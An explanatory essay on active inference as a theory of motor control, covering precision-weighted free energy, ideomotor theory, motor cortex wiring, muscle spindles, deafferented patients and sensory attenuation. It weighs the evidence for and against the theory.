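# Active inference: action as self-fulfilling prediction, and the role of sensory attenuation

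## Background: perception as prediction, and the problem that action raises

Active inference is a theory of how brains perceive and act. It belongs to predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and reduces the resulting errors. These theories were first developed to explain perception, especially vision. Active inference extends them to movement. An animal can get rid of a prediction error by revising the prediction or by moving so that its input fits the prediction. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues set out the theory in a series of papers beginning in 2009. Researchers have since tested it in robots and used it to model conditions such as Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia.

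In most accounts of motor control, the brain works out a command and sends it to the muscles. In active inference, the brain sends out a prediction of what the body is about to feel, and reflexes move the body until the prediction is true. This idea is simple, but it raises a problem because people predict many movements that they never make.

### An unseen hand

Suppose someone rests a hand under a table and tries to point, from above, to the spot where the fingertip lies. They can't see the hand, so they have to rely on two inexact sources, their memory of where the hand went and proprioception. Proprioception is the sense of the position, movement and force of one's own body, and it comes from receptors in the muscles and joints.

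A generative model describes how hidden causes, such as the position of the hand, produce sensory signals, such as the activity of the receptors. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, define it as a joint probability distribution over causes and consequences, which usually splits into a likelihood (which signals to expect from each position of the hand) and a prior (how probable each position was before any signal arrived). Given a belief about the hand's position, the model predicts a signal. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted signal and the one received.

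How much a prediction error should count depends on how noisy the signal is. A mismatch of 3 cm means little if the receptors are routinely off by 4 cm, but a lot if they are rarely off by as much as 1 cm. Precision is the inverse of the variance, and the more precise a signal or belief is, the more its errors count. Friston and Parr compare this weighting to the way a statistician judges an effect against its standard error. They propose that precision works in the brain as a gain, like a volume control, on the neurons that pass prediction errors upwards.

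People are fairly bad at locating their own hands when they can't see them. Healthy participants in *Proprioceptive measurements of perceived hand position using pointing and verbal localisation tasks* judged their hidden hand to be nearer the wrist than it was, some by more than 6 cm, and the bias grew by roughly 2–3 cm over time. Sight normally limits these errors. According to *Accuracy of hand localization is subject-specific and improved without performance feedback*, vision dominates proprioception when both are available, and the felt position of the hand drifts without vision.

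The rubber hand illusion relies on that dominance. *Recalibration of hand position sense during unconscious active and passive movement* describes an experimenter brushing a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time and in matching places. After about 10–15 seconds, most participants start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. When they close their eyes and point to where their own hand seems to be, they point too close to the rubber one.

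We would expect roughly this if the brain weights each source by its precision. But any theory in which the brain weights the senses by their reliability implies much the same result, so this isn't strong evidence for predictive processing in particular. Explaining a steady bias towards the wrist also requires something besides noise, such as a skewed prior.

### Free energy for one belief

The quantity that active inference says perception and action reduce is free energy. For the hand it takes a simple form. Let $\mu$ be the brain's belief about the hand's position, $\eta$ the position it expected beforehand (the mean of the prior), and $s$ the position that proprioception signals. Let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_p$ be the precisions of the signal and the prior. If the noise is Gaussian, then

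$$F(\mu, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_s (s-\mu)^2 + \pi_p (\mu-\eta)^2\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The squares come from the exponent of the Gaussian distribution when we take its logarithm. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) derives the same expression in terms of variances, dividing each squared error by its variance. It allows the predicted signal to be any function of the belief, whereas here the predicted signal is the belief itself. The remaining term in the paper's expression depends only on the variances, so it is constant if they are.

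In its general form, free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, $-\ln p(s)$, which measures how improbable the signal is under the model. Calculating surprisal directly requires summing the contributions of every possible cause, which is often intractable. Free energy can be calculated from only the signal, the model and a current belief. The formula above approximates free energy when the belief is a Gaussian narrow enough to be represented by its mean alone.

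To find the best belief, set the slope of $F$ with respect to $\mu$ to zero:

$$-\pi_s(s-\mu) + \pi_p(\mu-\eta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu^{*} = \frac{\pi_s s + \pi_p \eta}{\pi_s + \pi_p}.$$

This is the precision-weighted average of the signal and the prior. Suppose the person expects the hand to be 30 cm from the table's edge, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and proprioception places it at 36 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, and the best belief is 31.2 cm. If the signal were more precise, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the best belief would be 34.8 cm.

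A brain can reach this belief without solving the equation. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, shows that the belief can change gradually until it settles, with one weighted error moving it towards the signal and the other towards the prior. (Bogacz gives $F$ the opposite sign, so in the tutorial the belief changes to increase $F$ rather than decrease it.) In the tutorial's example, an animal judges the size of a food item from the light it reflects, which grows with the square of its size. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives a light intensity of 2, both with a variance of 1, and its belief settles at about 1.6. Because of the square, this is no longer a plain weighted average, but the same two errors still move the belief.

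### Changing the signal instead

At the best belief of 31.2 cm, $F$ is still 0.9 (leaving out the constant). Changing the belief $\mu$ further cannot lower it, because any step towards the signal adds more to the prior term than it removes from the signal term. But $F$ can still fall if the signal changes. If the hand moves from 36 cm to 30 cm, the signal moves with it, the belief returns to 30 cm, and both errors fall to zero.

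Adams, Shipp and Friston (2013), in *Predictions not commands*, put the choice in just these terms: the brain can change its predictions to suit the input, which is perception, or change what it samples so that the input suits the predictions, which is action. Written as a rule for an action $a$ that slides down the same slope,

$$\dot a = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = -\pi_s (s-\mu)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}.$$

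The prior term has dropped out because moving the hand affects free energy only through the signal. The rule now contains only the sensory error, its precision, and a factor for how the signal changes when the muscles act. In this theory, reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem handle that last factor. Nothing in the rule specifies a goal. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) states that the generative model "has no notion of action" and only produces predictions, which the agent then acts to fulfil.

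Their simplest demonstration shows that when a belief is held firmly enough, an agent removes an error by acting rather than by revising the belief. They gave a simulated agent a model in which it travels along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path, and put it in an environment where a passive body drifts to a halt. They made the agent's expectations about its own motion extremely precise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the evidence could not shift the belief and action had to remove the error. The agent traced the loops and kept tracing them when an outside force pushed it. With action switched off, the same pushes left it wandering around its resting point.

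This shows that the scheme can work in a toy world with a precision that the modellers chose by hand, but it is not evidence that brains use the scheme.

### From James to Friston

The psychology behind the idea is much older than the mathematics. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that a voluntary movement must be preceded by an anticipation of its perceptible effects, either how it will feel or what it will bring about. He saw no general need for a separate act of will. For example, someone deep in conversation may notice dust on their sleeve and brush it off without deciding to. James concluded that every representation of a movement "awakens in some degree the actual movement", and does so fully unless a contrary idea is present.

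The physiologist William Carpenter had already written about such "ideo-motor action", but as a curiosity. James took it to be "simply the normal process stripped of disguise". As *William James and British thought* points out, James's view means we have to explain why some ideas do not lead to action. Psychologists still disagree about how automatic the link is. *Ideomotor Action* reports that people automatically learn to associate actions with their outcomes, but not that they automatically carry out the actions. *Strong evidence for ideomotor theory* defends something close to James's claim.

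James said little about how an idea moves a muscle. Theories of motor control later offered a possible mechanism based on the set point, the value that a feedback loop works to maintain, like the setting on a thermostat. In the equilibrium point hypothesis, which the physiologist Anatol Feldman championed, the brain helps to set a threshold length for each muscle. A muscle stretched beyond its threshold contracts, so shifting the threshold moves the limb. William Powers's perceptual control theory claimed more broadly that organisms act to hold their sensory input at internal reference values, and that behaviour is whatever counteracts disturbances to that input.

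Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, identify these set points with predictions of what proprioception will register. They regard the theories as largely compatible, though they acknowledge that others dispute this for perceptual control theory. One difference they name is that Powers's perceptual signals are transformations of sensory data, whereas percepts in active inference are beliefs, which combine data with priors. This matters because evidence is supposed to change a belief, while a room's temperature never changes the thermostat's setting.

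The other source is work on perception. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, trace it from Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference in the nineteenth century, to Rao and Ballard's 1999 network model of visual cortex. In that model, higher layers predict the activity of lower ones and receive back only the prediction errors. Friston then showed that the network minimises a form of free energy, which gave the model a statistical justification.

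Friston and colleagues extended the scheme to action in their 2009 paper. In 2010 Friston and his co-workers applied it to eye movements and reaching. Their simulated arm reached for a lit target because its model included the expectation that the finger would be drawn there, as if by an elastic band. The model used an expected movement in place of a desired one, which expresses James's claim mathematically.

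### Two problems

James's doctrine came with two difficulties, and active inference inherits both.

One concerns the motionless body. Before an arm moves, its receptors correctly signal that it is at rest. The brain could remove the discrepancy simply by accepting that the arm is still. It would then stop predicting movement, and the reflexes would have nothing to correct. In the example of the hand, a precise enough signal moves the belief from 30 cm most of the way to 36 cm, so the person mostly believes, correctly, that the hand has not moved. Some error remains there only because the formula holds the prior fixed. A real expectation of moving is a belief that the same evidence can revise.

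James suggested trying to feel as if you were crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger tingles but stays straight. He thought this was because you also have in mind the idea of its not moving, and that the finger bends once that idea goes. In active inference, the obstacle is instead sensory evidence that the finger is not moving, and the proposed solution is that the brain gives such evidence less weight during its own movements (precision attenuation). The formulas alone do not show that this would help, because the precision $\pi_s$ also multiplies the push on the muscles. Lowering it everywhere would protect the prediction but also weaken the movement.

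The other difficulty arises when an observer watches someone else move. To follow a friend's reach for a cup, the observer has to predict how the reach will unfold, and the obvious way is to use the same model the observer uses to reach. Friston and Parr describe a simulation of handwriting that works this way, in which a unit that is active while the agent writes is also active, after a slight delay, when the agent only sees the writing. But a model used for reaching predicts how the arm feels as well as how it looks. If reflexes fulfil predictions about how the arm feels, then watching a reach should make the observer reach too.

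People do sometimes move along with someone they are watching. James quotes the philosopher Hermann Lotze on spectators whose arms move slightly with a swordsman's thrust. But observers usually stay still. The theory has to explain how they can predict another person's movement well enough to perceive it without the prediction making them move too.

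## How a prediction of a sensation becomes a movement

Both problems depend on what happens to a prediction between the brain and the muscles. We can follow one movement from start to finish, assuming for now that the brain can keep its prediction while the arm is still at rest.

### One reach, step by step

When someone reaches for a cup, the elbow has to straighten. In active inference, the reach starts in the brain's higher motor areas as a belief that the hand is travelling to the cup. Lower levels of the generative model turn this belief into more specific expectations about how the arm will look, what the skin will feel, and what the receptors in each muscle and joint will signal during the movement. Only the expectations about muscle and joint signals, called proprioceptive predictions, drive the muscles.

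The triceps, at the back of the upper arm, straightens the elbow and contains muscle spindles, stretch receptors that fire faster as the muscle lengthens. While the elbow is bent, the triceps is long and its spindles fire fast. The brain predicts a shorter triceps, and therefore slower firing. The prediction and the spindle signal meet in the spinal cord at the alpha motor neurons, the cells that make muscle fibres contract. Because the spindles signal more stretch than the brain predicted, the motor neurons fire and the triceps shortens. The spindles then fire more slowly, and the drive to the muscle fades as their signal approaches the prediction.

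The knee-jerk reflex uses the same loop. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, its spindles fire, and the muscle contracts and undoes the stretch. The tap creates a mismatch between signal and prediction by changing the signal, while a voluntary movement starts with a change in the prediction. *Predictions not commands* treats these as two uses of one mechanism. In its account, the prediction covers the whole course of the movement, including velocity and acceleration, whereas in the equilibrium point hypothesis the descending signals determine only a final position and torque.

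It is less clear how the spinal cord might subtract one signal from the other. In one circuit that Adams and colleagues propose, stretch signals excite the motor neurons and descending predictions inhibit them. But some cortical neurons in primates connect directly to motor neurons and excite them, and two excitatory signals add up instead of cancelling. For subtraction to work in this pathway, sensory signals would have to inhibit the motor neurons through intermediate cells. The proposed circuits fit the known anatomy, but that doesn't show that motor neurons compute prediction errors.

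### The action equation

The earlier rule for action covered a single signal. Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2014), in *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays*, give the general form:

$$\dot a = -\left(\frac{\partial \tilde\varepsilon}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\Pi\,\tilde\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon = \tilde s-\tilde g(\tilde\mu).$$

Here $a$ is the action, which can be thought of as the level of muscle activation, and $\dot a$ is its rate of change. The prediction error $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the signal $\tilde s$ minus the signal $\tilde g(\tilde\mu)$ that the model predicts from the current beliefs $\tilde\mu$. A tilde means that a quantity comes with its velocity, acceleration and so on. The matrix $\Pi$ contains the precisions of the signals. The factor $\partial\tilde\varepsilon/\partial a$ is the sensitivity of the errors to action. It equals the sensitivity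 of the signal to action, since action changes the signal but not the prediction. The transpose $\top$ means that the product sums the contributions of all the receptors.

Suppose the triceps spindles fire at 20 impulses per second and the brain predicts 12, so the error is 8. Suppose each extra unit of contraction lowers the firing rate by 0.5, giving a sensitivity of −0.5, and the precision is 0.25. Then contraction grows at $-(-0.5)(0.25)(8) = 1$ unit per second. Once the firing rate has fallen to 14, contraction grows at only 0.25 units per second. At 12, contraction stops growing and stays at the level it has reached, because the equation sets how fast contraction changes, not how strong it is. With four times the precision, contraction would grow four times as fast for the same error, and with zero precision the error would have no effect on it.

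In a simulation, the programmer supplies the sensitivity term. Reflexes can replace it in the body because contracting a muscle reduces its stretch. A spindle that excites its own muscle's motor neurons therefore changes the stretch in the right direction without any calculation.

Perrinet and colleagues apply the equation to an eye that follows a moving target. In their simulated world, the eye moves when action pushes it and otherwise drifts slowly back to the centre. In the agent's generative model, the target attracts the eye, much as it attracted the finger in the reaching simulation, and there is no push from action. This description of the mechanics is false, but it leads the agent to move its gaze to the target.

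The simulation also deals with delays, which are a problem for any theory that relies on feedback. In humans, an image takes about 50 ms to reach the visual areas that detect motion, and a signal takes about another 40 ms to reach the eye muscles. A tennis ball at 20 m/s travels 1.8 m in that time. Perrinet and colleagues compensate by extrapolating from the motion that the agent already represents:

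$$s(t+\tau)=s(t)+\tau s'(t)+\tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 s''(t)+\cdots$$

The correction is accurate if the agent has the right values for its own delays and the target moves smoothly. Like people, the agent can't anticipate a sudden turn. Human eyes take at least about 100 ms to start following an unpredictable target.

### What standard motor control needs instead

The main rival is optimal control, in which the brain chooses the commands that minimise a cost function, such as a combination of error and effort. *Embodied skillful performance* (Hipólito, Baltieri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as three modules. An inverse model computes the muscle commands that would produce a desired movement. A forward model receives a copy of each command, the efference copy, and predicts what the movement will feel like. A state estimator works out where the body is, in modern versions by combining the forward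 model's prediction with sensory feedback. The inverse model then uses this estimate to compute the next command.

Active inference does not need an efference copy, because the signal sent to the spinal cord is already a sensory prediction. The same generative model sends related predictions to the areas that handle vision and touch. Prior beliefs about how the movement will unfold replace the cost function. The only part of the inverse model that remains is the step from a predicted sensory signal from the muscle to a contraction, which the reflex can perform.

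Adams and colleagues regard this last change as a major advantage, since working backwards from a desired movement to muscle commands is a hard problem with no unique answer. I think the advantage is smaller than it looks, because some of the difficulty moves to another step. Bradshaw, Press and Davis point out in *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) that a speaker who intends a certain sound still has to find the position of the tongue and lips that would produce it. This requires running the generative model backwards, and how the brain learns to do so is an open problem for the theory.

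Forces between joints are a further difficulty. A swinging forearm exerts torques on the upper arm, so the right contraction at one joint depends on the others. Some neurons in the primary motor cortex combine information about torques at several joints, as an inverse model would have to. Adams and colleagues reply that these neurons could equally belong to a generative model. That seems right, but it means such recordings can't favor either theory.

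A more promising test is whether the output of motor cortex has the same effect in every posture. A fixed command to a muscle should produce the same contraction wherever the limb is, whereas a prediction of the limb's final position should produce different contractions from different starting points. When the neuroscientist Michael Graziano stimulated points in monkeys' motor cortex for half a second, the arm moved to a particular place wherever it had started. Critics object that such long stimulation overrides the cortex's normal output. In humans, Raptis and colleagues found that the same magnetic pulse over the motor cortex activated the wrist muscles differently when the wrist was bent than when it was extended. But the wrist's position may also have changed how the cortex responded to the pulse. An optimal controller would adjust its commands to posture too, so these results are stronger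 evidence against fixed muscle commands than against optimal control.

### Perturbing the voice

Speech lets researchers compare the theories on the same behaviour. In a typical experiment, a person reads words aloud into a microphone and hears their own voice through headphones less than 50 ms later. The experimenter can alter the sound before it reaches the headphones, for example by raising a resonance of the vocal tract so that "head" sounds more like "had". Speakers respond by lowering that resonance in their own speech, usually without noticing.

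If the sound is shifted on random trials, people partly correct for the shift within a few hundred milliseconds, a response called compensation. If the shift is the same on every trial, the correction grows over tens of trials and persists for a while after the sound returns to normal, which is called adaptation. Bradshaw and colleagues compare how active inference and two established models explain these responses.

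| Model | What moves the mouth | Where the predicted sound comes from | Effect of a random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Pre-planned commands plus corrections from feedback | A stored target range for the intended sound | Corrects the current word and leaves the stored plan alone |
| State feedback control | Commands based on an estimate of where the tongue and lips are | An efference copy of the commands | Changes the estimate and leaves the learned mapping alone |
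| Active inference | Reflexes that fulfil proprioceptive predictions | The generative model | Slightly changes the learned link between mouth positions and sounds |

In Bradshaw and colleagues' account of active inference, an auditory error can't move the muscles directly. The speaker first revises what a given mouth position is expected to sound like. Running the revised model backwards from the intended sound gives a new mouth position, and reflexes then fulfil the new proprioceptive prediction. Compensation and adaptation both work this way, but they differ in how much the model changes, because erratic feedback gets low precision and consistent feedback gets high precision.

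Even one random shift should therefore affect later speech. Hantzsch and colleagues tested this by pooling studies with more than 90 participants in total, and found that speakers carried some of their correction over to the next, unaltered trial. Bradshaw and colleagues call this finding arguably incompatible with the other two models, in which lasting changes require consistent errors.

I think this is modest evidence for active inference. The result suggests that compensation and adaptation share a mechanism, but DIVA could produce the same carry-over if its stored plan were updated slightly after every error. The result also doesn't show whether the signals that reach the muscles are predictions or commands.

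The models also differ in how they calculate error. In DIVA, a sound anywhere inside the target range produces no error, whereas in state feedback control, shifts of equal size produce equal errors. Niziolek and Guenther found a pattern between these two predictions, in which people corrected for shifts that stayed within a vowel category but corrected more for shifts of the same size that crossed into another vowel. Bradshaw and colleagues explain this by treating the prediction as a probability distribution whose limits match the category boundaries. They acknowledge that other Bayesian models can do the same. Matching the limits to the boundaries is also an extra assumption, since the error under a plain Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre.

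So far the active inference account of these experiments has been given only in words. An earlier simulation by Najnin and Banerjee reproduced stages of learning to speak, from babbling to syllables, but Bradshaw and colleagues list simulating compensation and adaptation as future work. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether one set of precisions would fit both.

### The wiring of motor cortex

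Adams and colleagues base much of their case on anatomy. In the visual system, forward connections run from the eye towards higher areas. They tend to end in layer 4, the middle layer of the cortex, and they drive their target cells strongly. Backward connections run the other way, avoid layer 4, spread more widely, and mainly modulate how cells respond to other input. In predictive processing, forward connections carry errors and backward ones carry predictions. The descending connections from motor cortex should therefore look like backward ones if they carry predictions and, Adams and colleagues argue, like forward ones if they carry commands.

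On most measures, the motor system's descending connections look like backward connections. In monkeys, primary motor cortex receives input from more neurons in premotor cortex, which is higher in the hierarchy, than in area 5, a sensory area. Yet when experimenters stimulated area 5, 90% of the motor cortex neurons they recorded responded, compared with 30% when they stimulated premotor cortex. The ascending connections therefore seem to be the stronger drivers, even though there are fewer of them.

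Drug experiments showed a similar asymmetry. NMDA receptors respond to a signal only if the cell is already active, which suits them to modulation. Blocking them affected 10% of the motor cortex neurons that responded to input from primary sensory cortex, but about 55% of those responding to the supplementary motor area, another higher motor region. The connections from the cortex to the spinal cord also resemble backward connections. Single fibres have weak effects on motor neurons, the effects grow with repetition, and one fibre can reach the motor neurons of several muscles.

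The match between motor and sensory cortex is imperfect. Backward connections in sensory cortex come mostly from the deep layers, but descending connections between motor areas come largely from the superficial ones. Adams and colleagues respond that a larger share of descending than ascending motor connections still comes from the deep layers. Another mismatch is that some ascending connections between motor areas end in all layers instead of concentrating in the middle. Adams and colleagues concede that the evidence on where connections end comes from "an uncomfortably small number of reports".

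The larger weakness is that the argument infers function from anatomy by assuming that a command must drive its target strongly and ignore context. But a command could reach the muscles through spinal circuits that combine it with other signals, and it would then need many of the properties the argument attributes to predictions. The anatomy seems to me good evidence that motor cortex doesn't control muscles one by one, but weaker evidence that it sends predictions.

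Layer 4 provides a separate argument, because it is prominent in sensory cortex, where it receives ascending signals, but thin and hard to identify in motor cortex. Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013), in *Reflections on agranular architecture*, suggest that motor cortex has little use for this layer because spinal reflexes remove proprioceptive errors by moving the body, whereas sensory areas need errors to revise their predictions. They add that motor cortex has to be shielded from proprioceptive errors, or it would correctly infer that the intended movement wasn't happening. They prefer to call the descending signals "intentions", since reflexes determine the precise forces.

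The development of the motor cortex partly fits this account. Layer 4 is clearly visible in the motor cortex of a human foetus at eight months and recedes later. Shipp and colleagues suggest that it recedes as the infant learns to move and fewer errors need to travel upwards. They also cite a link between an abnormally persistent layer 4 and severe motor impairment in infants with cerebral palsy. But the impairment could equally stop the layer from receding, or early brain damage could cause both.

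Motor cortex also receives plenty of sensory input. Some of its neurons respond quickly when an experimenter moves a limb, and these responses contribute to slower reflexes that pass through the cortex. This is consistent with the theory, because lifting an unexpectedly heavy cup should produce errors that spinal reflexes can't remove alone. But a thin layer 4 is weaker evidence of shielding the more sensory input motor cortex uses.

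Shipp and colleagues offer a sharper test. If separate cells encode expectations and errors, then predictable motion to the right should excite the expectation cells tuned to rightward motion and reduce activity in the error cells tuned to it. This would test the general scheme in visual cortex, but not the claim about motor commands.

### Muscle spindles and their gain

In Merton's servo hypothesis, from the 1950s, the brain also set a target and left the rest to reflexes. It would activate gamma motor neurons, which adjust the spindles, and the stretch reflex would then contract the muscle to the matching length. The hypothesis failed because alpha and gamma motor neurons turned out to fire together rather than in sequence. The stretch reflex was also too weak to produce large changes in force from small changes in length.

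Active inference avoids the first objection because its descending predictions act directly on the alpha motor neurons. Answering the second requires a way to strengthen the reflex. Adams and colleagues propose that the brain also predicts the precision of the errors and adjusts the response accordingly, partly by making alpha motor neurons more excitable and partly by using gamma motor neurons to make the spindles more sensitive.

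Recent work on spindles is compatible with this proposal. Physiologists have traditionally held that gamma neurons fire along with alpha neurons to keep the spindles working as the muscle shortens. According to the 2022 review *Human muscle spindles are wired to function as controllable signal-processing devices*, this can't explain why mammals have a separate gamma system, because other nerve fibres, the beta efferents, could do the same job. The review argues that the brain tunes spindles independently of muscle contraction. Recording from human gamma neurons is almost impossible, and only one study claims to have done it, so researchers record the spindles' output instead.

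In *Passive Proprioceptive Training Alters the Sensitivity of Muscle Spindles to Imposed Movements*, Ackerley, Samain-Aupic and Ribot-Ciscar (2022) moved people's ankles for them and found that this training changed how sensitive the muscle spindles were. In a companion experiment, 32 people judged the direction of ankle movements, and half of them heard a sound marking a reference position during training. If sensitivity can change when people aren't moving themselves, the spindles' responses don't depend only on muscle activity.

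We'd expect this if gamma neurons help to control precision, but it also fits other theories in which the brain can tune its sensors. A more specific test would vary how reliable proprioception is for a task and check whether spindle sensitivity changes as active inference requires.

Tuning the spindles also affects the problem of the motionless body. The theory requires two kinds of gain. The ascending gain is how strongly bodily errors correct beliefs in the brain, and the reflex gain is how strongly they drive the muscles. Adams and colleagues assign these to different places, so in principle the brain could turn one down and keep the other up. But spindles send signals to both the motor neurons and the brain. Making them more sensitive would strengthen both the reflex and the evidence that the arm is still, unless something blocks that evidence on its way up.

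Models of the spinal cord may help clarify how much the reflexes can do. The 2025 study *Closed-loop coupling of both physiological spindle model and spinal pathways* simulates reaching with a spindle model and known spinal circuits, which lets researchers add or remove individual pathways. It also cites earlier models in which spinal circuits made new movements easier to learn. Such results support giving the spinal cord a large role, but motor commands could use the same circuits.

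### Moving without proprioception

People who lose the large sensory nerve fibres from their limbs lose all feeling of where those limbs are, but they can still move them. This seems to be a serious problem for a theory in which movement consists of correcting proprioceptive errors.

Adams and colleagues reply that there can still be an error when the sensory signal is missing. The descending prediction still reaches the motor neurons, and with nothing to oppose it, the whole prediction acts as an error. Vision can then help the brain correct the movement. This reply works best for the direct pathway, where predictions excite the motor neurons. In the circuit where stretch signals provide the excitation and predictions inhibit it, losing the stretch signals would leave nothing to make the muscle contract, unless excitation came from elsewhere.

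In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance (2017) accepts that the reply explains why these patients can move, but argues that it doesn't explain why some of them move so accurately. One patient, G.O., could draw figures of eight in the air and carry out many learned hand movements quickly and accurately without useful feedback from his hands. Messier and colleagues studied another patient, who reached for remembered targets with his eyes closed. He made much larger errors than healthy people at slow and natural speeds, but not at high speed.

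A missing sensory signal poses a problem because the same prediction should then produce a much larger error. If the brain predicts a signal of 12 and a healthy arm supplies 10, the error is 2. If the signal is missing, the error is 12, and the muscle should respond six times as strongly. Under the action equation, contraction should also keep growing, because the error no longer shrinks as the arm moves. To stop the arm at the right place, the brain would have to change its prediction at the right moment without feedback, which would make the prediction work much like a pre-planned command.

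The theories also differ on how speed should affect the patient. In standard theories, a fast reach is nearly over before feedback can help, so healthy people also depend on a plan and the patient is at little disadvantage. Vance argues that in active inference, the prediction errors at the motor neurons should be wrong at every speed.

The best reply Vance considers is that the patient's brain has learned to send different predictions that produce the right contractions without feedback. Vance raises three objections. Vance knows of no reports of patients going through a period of relearning. G.O. could draw figures of eight but couldn't grasp a pen. He could also still drive his old car, even at night, but couldn't learn to drive a new one.

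I don't find these objections decisive. Researchers may not have studied patients early enough to see them relearn. Holding a pen requires constant adjustments of force, so losing feedback could make it impossible however well the brain had revised its predictions. The car is harder to explain, because a brain that had relearned how to control its limbs should probably manage a new set of pedals. Still, the reply needs evidence that such relearning happens, and without it the reply mainly protects the theory from the results. These patients seem to me a real difficulty for the version of active inference in which spinal errors determine the muscle response.

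Vance also asks why the patients feel nothing in their limbs. According to predictive processing, experience depends on predictions and their precision, and under active inference, the patients need proprioceptive predictions to move these limbs. So they should feel something, especially when vision supplies some of the missing corrections. This argument is weaker because it relies on a disputed account of what produces conscious experience, which a defender could give up while keeping the theory of movement.

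Studies of speech don't yet show whether movement needs proprioception. Researchers have numbed people's mouths and found effects on speech that range from negligible to significant. But Bradshaw and colleagues note that the samples were small, that one common nerve block may fail 20–25% of the time, and that numbing probably affects touch more than proprioception.

Vance proposes keeping predictive processing but dropping active inference. In this account, motor commands travel along one pathway, as in optimal control. An efference copy lets the brain predict what the movement will feel like, and the movement prevents the prediction error that would arise if the body stayed still. Patients without proprioception can move because their command pathway is intact, and they do relatively well at fast movements because these depend less on feedback.

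This explains the patients more easily, but it brings back the inverse model that active inference was meant to avoid. Prediction error also explains less. The brain predicts the results of whatever command it has issued, so any command that works as expected would prevent prediction error equally well. Something else, such as a cost function, has to determine whether the person reaches for the cup or the plate.

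Separate pathways also let the brain track where the arm is while a command moves it somewhere else, an advantage Vance emphasises. In active inference, the same proprioceptive pathway has to carry both the prediction of where the arm will go and the sensory evidence of where it is, and the two conflict before the reach begins.

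## Why the senses must be discounted for movement to start

Suppose an arm is hanging at rest, at position 0, and the brain predicts that it is raised, at position 1. The prior has a mean of 1 and a precision of 4, while the proprioceptive signal is 0. If the sensory precision is 16, the brain's updated belief is the precision-weighted average (4 × 1 + 16 × 0)/20 = 0.2, so it predicts very little movement. Lowering the sensory precision to 1 raises the belief to 0.8, and the brain still predicts most of the movement.

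Precision attenuation, the lowered weight on the senses during movement, is meant to produce the second case. In *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) say that only active inference claims that movement requires this attenuation. Standard motor control theory also allows for weaker sensations during movement, but doesn't need them for movement to start. *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference* (2026), which applies the idea to stuttering, calls the belief that one is already moving "transiently false" and suggests that attenuation matters especially at the start of a word. However, its model assumes the attenuation and doesn't simulate it.

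The average describes a single moment. To see what happens over time, suppose that reflexes raise the arm at a speed equal to the gap between its believed and actual positions, and that the belief keeps updating as the arm rises. In one unit of time, the arm covers 55% of the distance with a sensory precision of 1, but only 18% with a precision of 16. After five units, the figures are 98% and 63%. Precise senses therefore slow the arm, but they stop it from going far only if the expectation of moving fades or the brain revises it early enough.

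This calculation also assumes that the reflexes are equally strong in both cases. If sensory precision multiplied the reflex as well, as it does in the action equation, the initial push would be 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 with precise senses and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 with imprecise ones. Attenuation therefore helps here only if it lowers the ascending gain but not the reflex gain.

### An agent that presses on itself

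Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) simulated the proposal in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*. Their agent produces a force, much as a person does by pressing a finger against the other hand. The force fades with a time constant of about 400 ms unless the agent keeps renewing it. An outside force can also press on the agent.

The agent has two senses. Proprioception registers only the force that the agent produces, $x_i$. Touch registers the sum of that force and any outside force, $x_e$. In the agent's generative model, the two signals are

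$$s_p = x_i + \text{noise}, \qquad s_s = x_i + x_e + \text{noise}.$$

Touch alone can't show whether a force came from the agent or from outside, so the agent has to compare touch with proprioception. The generative model also includes a hidden cause that starts each force, and otherwise treats the two forces alike. As in the earlier simulations, the model leaves out action.

As the agent's estimate of its own force rises, the precision of its senses falls, and a larger value of the attenuation parameter, γ, makes it fall further. A rise in the estimated cause of the force lowers precision in the same way. This matters at the start of a movement, because the agent can expect the cause before there is any force to feel. If only the force counted, the agent would have to believe it was already pressing before it could discount the evidence that it wasn't.

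To make the agent press, Brown and colleagues gave it a prior belief that the internal cause would rise briefly to 1 and fall again. They expressed precision on a natural logarithmic scale, where each unit multiplies precision by about 2.7. The prior's log precision was 6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. Because the simulation starts with this intention in place, it tests whether an intention can persist despite contrary evidence but does not show how one forms.

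With γ at 6, the agent moved normally. Its belief in the force grew, its reflexes produced that force, and the sensations closely matched the predictions. While pressing, the agent became less certain how much force it was applying.

With γ at 2, the same intention produced little movement. Sensory precision stayed too high, and the agent inferred with high confidence that nothing was happening. Since it no longer predicted a change in proprioception, the reflexes had little to correct. Brown and colleagues present this run as a simulation of akinesia, the inability to start a movement.

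### Half a movement or none

Brown and colleagues then repeated the simulation with values of γ from 6 down to −4. A negative value makes the senses more precise during movement instead of less. The agent's force fell gradually as γ decreased and was about half its maximum at γ = 2, where they say the prior and the senses are equally precise.

This doesn't fit their account of the single run at γ = 2, where they write that the senses were more precise than the prior and that action was "profoundly suppressed". Half the normal force produces a weak movement, but it isn't akinesia.

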